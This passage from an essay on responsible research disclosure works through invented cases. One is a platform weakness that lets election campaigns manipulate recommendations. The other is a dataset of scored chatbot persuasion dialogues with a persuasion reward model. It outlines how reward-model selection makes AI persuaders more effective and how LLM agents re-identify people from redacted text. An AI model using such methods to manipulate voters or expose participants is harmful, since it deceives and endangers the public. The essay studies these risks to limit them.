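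European guidance gives the team some leverage. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that election safeguards be in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least a month afterwards. To follow this, the platform would have to act by about day 26, even if the month is counted back from voting day rather than from the start of the electoral period. The guidelines also advise platforms to have outsiders test whether their recommender systems are open to manipulation, which the team has just done without being asked.

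The team tells the election authority on day 7, with 49 days to go. If the platform hasn't answered by day 14, the team goes to the national regulator and the Commission. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*, the Commission can demand information or open formal proceedings when it receives evidence that a platform's measures are unsuitable. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* describes a planned EU protocol for coordinating responses to serious incidents such as election interference. The team should ask whether the protocol is in operation yet, but not rely on it.

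The team's own rule against publishing in the 30 days before a vote applies from day 26 until the vote on day 56. The ordinary publication date, day 90, is 34 days after the vote, so it still holds. If anyone sees a campaign using the signal before day 90, the seven-day deadline applies instead.

#### If the platform can't fix it

Before publishing on day 90, the team repeats the test with new accounts. Suppose it is 95% sure that the weakness is gone. It assumes that publishing the signal would raise each campaign's chance of having the signal from 10% to 60%, and that ten outside teams would each have a 10% better chance of building a countermeasure worth 15 units.

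- Added misuse: 25 × 0.50 × 8 × 0.05 = 5
- Defensive gain: 10 × 0.10 × 15 = 15

The team publishes the signal. If the platform can't remove the weakness, because honest newcomers produce the same signal, the added misuse becomes 25 × 0.50 × 8 = 100 while the gain is still 15. The team then keeps the signal private and publishes the size of the effect, the platform's reply and advice for users. The added misuse equals the gain when there is a 15% chance that the weakness still works, so the team needs to be more than 85% sure of the fix before it publishes the signal.

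A real case complicates this rule. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of accounts could push a phrase into Twitter's list of trending topics by posting it together and quickly deleting the posts, because the software didn't check whether the posts still existed. The researchers told Twitter in July 2019, and it acknowledged the attacks. They wrote again in June 2020, and it promised to pass the report on. The attacks were still happening in February 2021, although the researchers had suggested the simple remedy of counting deletions against a trend. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reported that Twitter had still not stopped them. The invented team's estimate of a 50% chance of a fix within eight weeks may be too high.

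Publishing was still reasonable because the attackers already knew the method. They had used it since 2015 and sold it as a service, and it accounted for at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey. If 90% of the campaigns in the invented case already had the signal and publication raised that to 95%, the added misuse would be 25 × 0.05 × 8 = 10, less than the gain of 15. The 2023 study used the same unfixed weakness to identify bots in bulk. An unfixable weakness is therefore a reason to withhold publication only while few attackers know about it.

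#### What reviewers and critics would say

Reviewers would ask how the test accounts affected other people. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) defends such accounts as an established method for non-commercial, public-interest research, provided that nobody's privacy suffers. That study collected only public content, but the invented team's accounts also sent false signals, which moved posts in real people's feeds during an election campaign. The panel would ask how many people saw those posts and whether any were political. The team used recipes and stopped each test after an hour, which is a good answer, but it should have shown the panel this design before the first test.

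The panel agrees to these routes:

| Part | Route |
|---|---|
| Finding and method | Open on day 90 |
| Exact signal | Private to the platform, then open on day 90 if the new test finds the weakness gone |
| Feed records | Approved projects only, in a secure environment, because they contain other people's posts |
| Code that runs the accounts | Closed |

Voters have the best case for publishing at once. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, van Eeden and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Dutch parliament, notes that Romania's 2024 election was declared invalid after alleged manipulation on social media. People who learn of an unfixed weakness only after voting may distrust the result even if no campaign used it. The team's estimate leaves out that harm. It rates the warning as 10 units more harmful than the private report, so anyone who thinks keeping voters uninformed does more than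 10 units of harm should choose the warning.

The team should follow the 90-day timetable and publish, even though other platforms rank posts in similar ways and the paper could give manipulators something to try elsewhere. The timetable already covers weaknesses that several platforms may share. Experts told Ex and colleagues that platforms don't seem to take even simple steps such as removing fake accounts. If auditors never published, a platform would have little reason to answer the next private report.

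### Twenty thousand scored dialogues

A third team has recorded 20,000 conversations in which a chatbot tried to change a volunteer's mind about a policy. Each record holds the text, the volunteer's rating before and after, and their age, region and party. The team has also trained a reward model on the data to predict how far a reply will move someone.

The best evidence of how much such data helps a persuader comes from the UK experiments mentioned earlier, which had almost 77,000 participants and are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations, had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the reply that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points of persuasion on average across two open models. A small model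 that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model from 2024.

Other results from the same experiments make the data look less valuable. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A one-line instruction to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to persuade. The gain from the reward model might add to that, since the reward model chose among replies to the same instruction. Twenty thousand conversations is about a third of the number Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025, and they didn't report how the gain depends on the amount of data.

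Some comparable material is already public. Anthropic has released 3,882 arguments with readers' ratings from before and after reading, which *Persuasion Index* uses as a test set. *ToMAP* (2025) trained AI persuaders on 18,200 items from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) built training exercises from existing records of people persuading each other, and even small models improved significantly.

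The team assumes that 40 firms are able and willing to train a persuader, that posting the scored dialogues would raise each firm's chance of having a good one by 25 points, and that each good persuader would cause 6 extra units of harm. It also assumes that posting the dialogues would raise each of 15 defenders' chances of having a countermeasure by 5 points, and that each countermeasure would prevent 40 units of harm.

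- Added misuse: 40 × 0.25 × 6 = 60
- Defensive gain: 15 × 0.05 × 40 = 30

So the scored dialogues shouldn't go online, but the margin is thin. If the harm per firm were under 3 units, the answer would reverse, and the evidence on training doesn't rule that out.

#### If someone can identify the participants

The team first plans to compromise by posting the conversations without the scores and with names removed. It assumes 2 units of harm from misuse, because unscored text is easy to find, and a gain of 60 research teams × 0.02 × 10 = 12 units. It also assumes that one in 10,000 participants is identifiable, which makes two people, and counts 0.1 units of harm for each. The total harm is 2.2 units, less than the gain of 12, so the team can post the text.

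Recent experiments suggest that one in 10,000 is far too low. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that the agents correctly named nine. Each attempt in their main experiments cost $1 to $4, so trying all 20,000 dialogues would cost $20,000 to $80,000. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined the full set of 1,250 interviews that included these 33 and verified 43 matches to named people, or 3.4%.

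At that rate the invented dataset would expose 680 people. The harm would be 680 × 0.1 + 2 = 70 units, against a gain of 12, and the conversations would have to stay off the open web. The decision would change if the rate fell below 0.5%, or 100 people. Volunteers who discuss transport policy probably reveal less about themselves than people interviewed about their jobs, so the true rate may be below 3.4%. But the team can't rely on deleting names to lower it. Wen and Li masked names and similar details in a sample of synthetic interviews that agents had been able to identify, and at least one agent still succeeded on 85% of them. Replacing details with false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, but would also leave scientists with false data.

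The team can measure its own rate by testing whether AI agents can identify, say, 600 consenting volunteers. If the agents identify none of them, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.5%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of 600 failures in a row. The test would cost $600 to $2,400. The team should publish the rate but not the agent or its instructions. Lermen and colleagues likewise described their attack only in outline. Passing this test once isn't enough to justify posting the text, since copies will stay online while agents improve.

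Other teams have been more open. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) released 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, along with each person's date of birth, gender, education, type of work and personality answers. All participants gave informed consent, but the files can be linked, so anyone who identifies a person from the text can also see how they answered questions about being lazy or having trouble paying bills.

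The personal columns would not make a persuader much more effective, since tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average in the 2025 experiments. But age, region and party would help someone identify a participant, so the invented team removes them unless an approved project needs them.

| Part | Route |
|---|---|
| Findings, prompts, analysis code, summary tables | Open |
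| 200 dialogues whose participants have reread them and agreed | Open |
| The remaining dialogues, with scores | Approved projects only, in a secure environment |
| Age, region and party | The same, and only if the research question needs them |
| Reward model | Deleted after an outside scientist has checked the results |

The team considered posting only the dialogues on harmless subjects. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that models trained on persuasion about harmless topics became more inclined to persuade people on harmful ones, which is a reason for caution. The experiment measured how inclined the models were to persuade, not how persuasive they were, so it doesn't contradict the weak results from imitation training.

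#### Telling the participants, and answering the critics

No company can fix the volunteers' open-mindedness, so the team notifies the volunteers instead, 60 days before it deposits anything. It explains who might read their conversations and removes those of anyone who objects. It contacts the archive while the experiment is still running, so that access controls are in place when the paper comes out. Reviewers would start with the consent form. If it promised only that the team would "anonymise" the data, the volunteers haven't agreed to let strangers read what they wrote.

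The team has strong reasons to publish everything. Similar data is already public, a one-line prompt may make a model as persuasive as a reward model does, and researchers outside well-connected universities would wait longest if access were restricted. If misuse were the only concern, these reasons might be enough. Privacy is the deciding reason not to publish everything, because volunteers discussed their politics with a chatbot and can't withdraw those conversations once strangers have copies.

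The team deletes the reward model, because a critic who would publish nothing could fairly ask why it kept a trained persuader at all. An approved project with a good reason can retrain one inside the secure environment. The archive should keep the dialogues, though the same critic might want them destroyed too. The 2025 researchers could not have discovered that their reward model made the open models about 2 percentage points less accurate without keeping the conversations and checking the claims in them. The archive should repeat the identification test every year with current agents and withdraw any dialogue that an agent matches to its author. If another group publishes a scored collection as large as this one, the panel should reconsider its decision on the scores, but not on the text.
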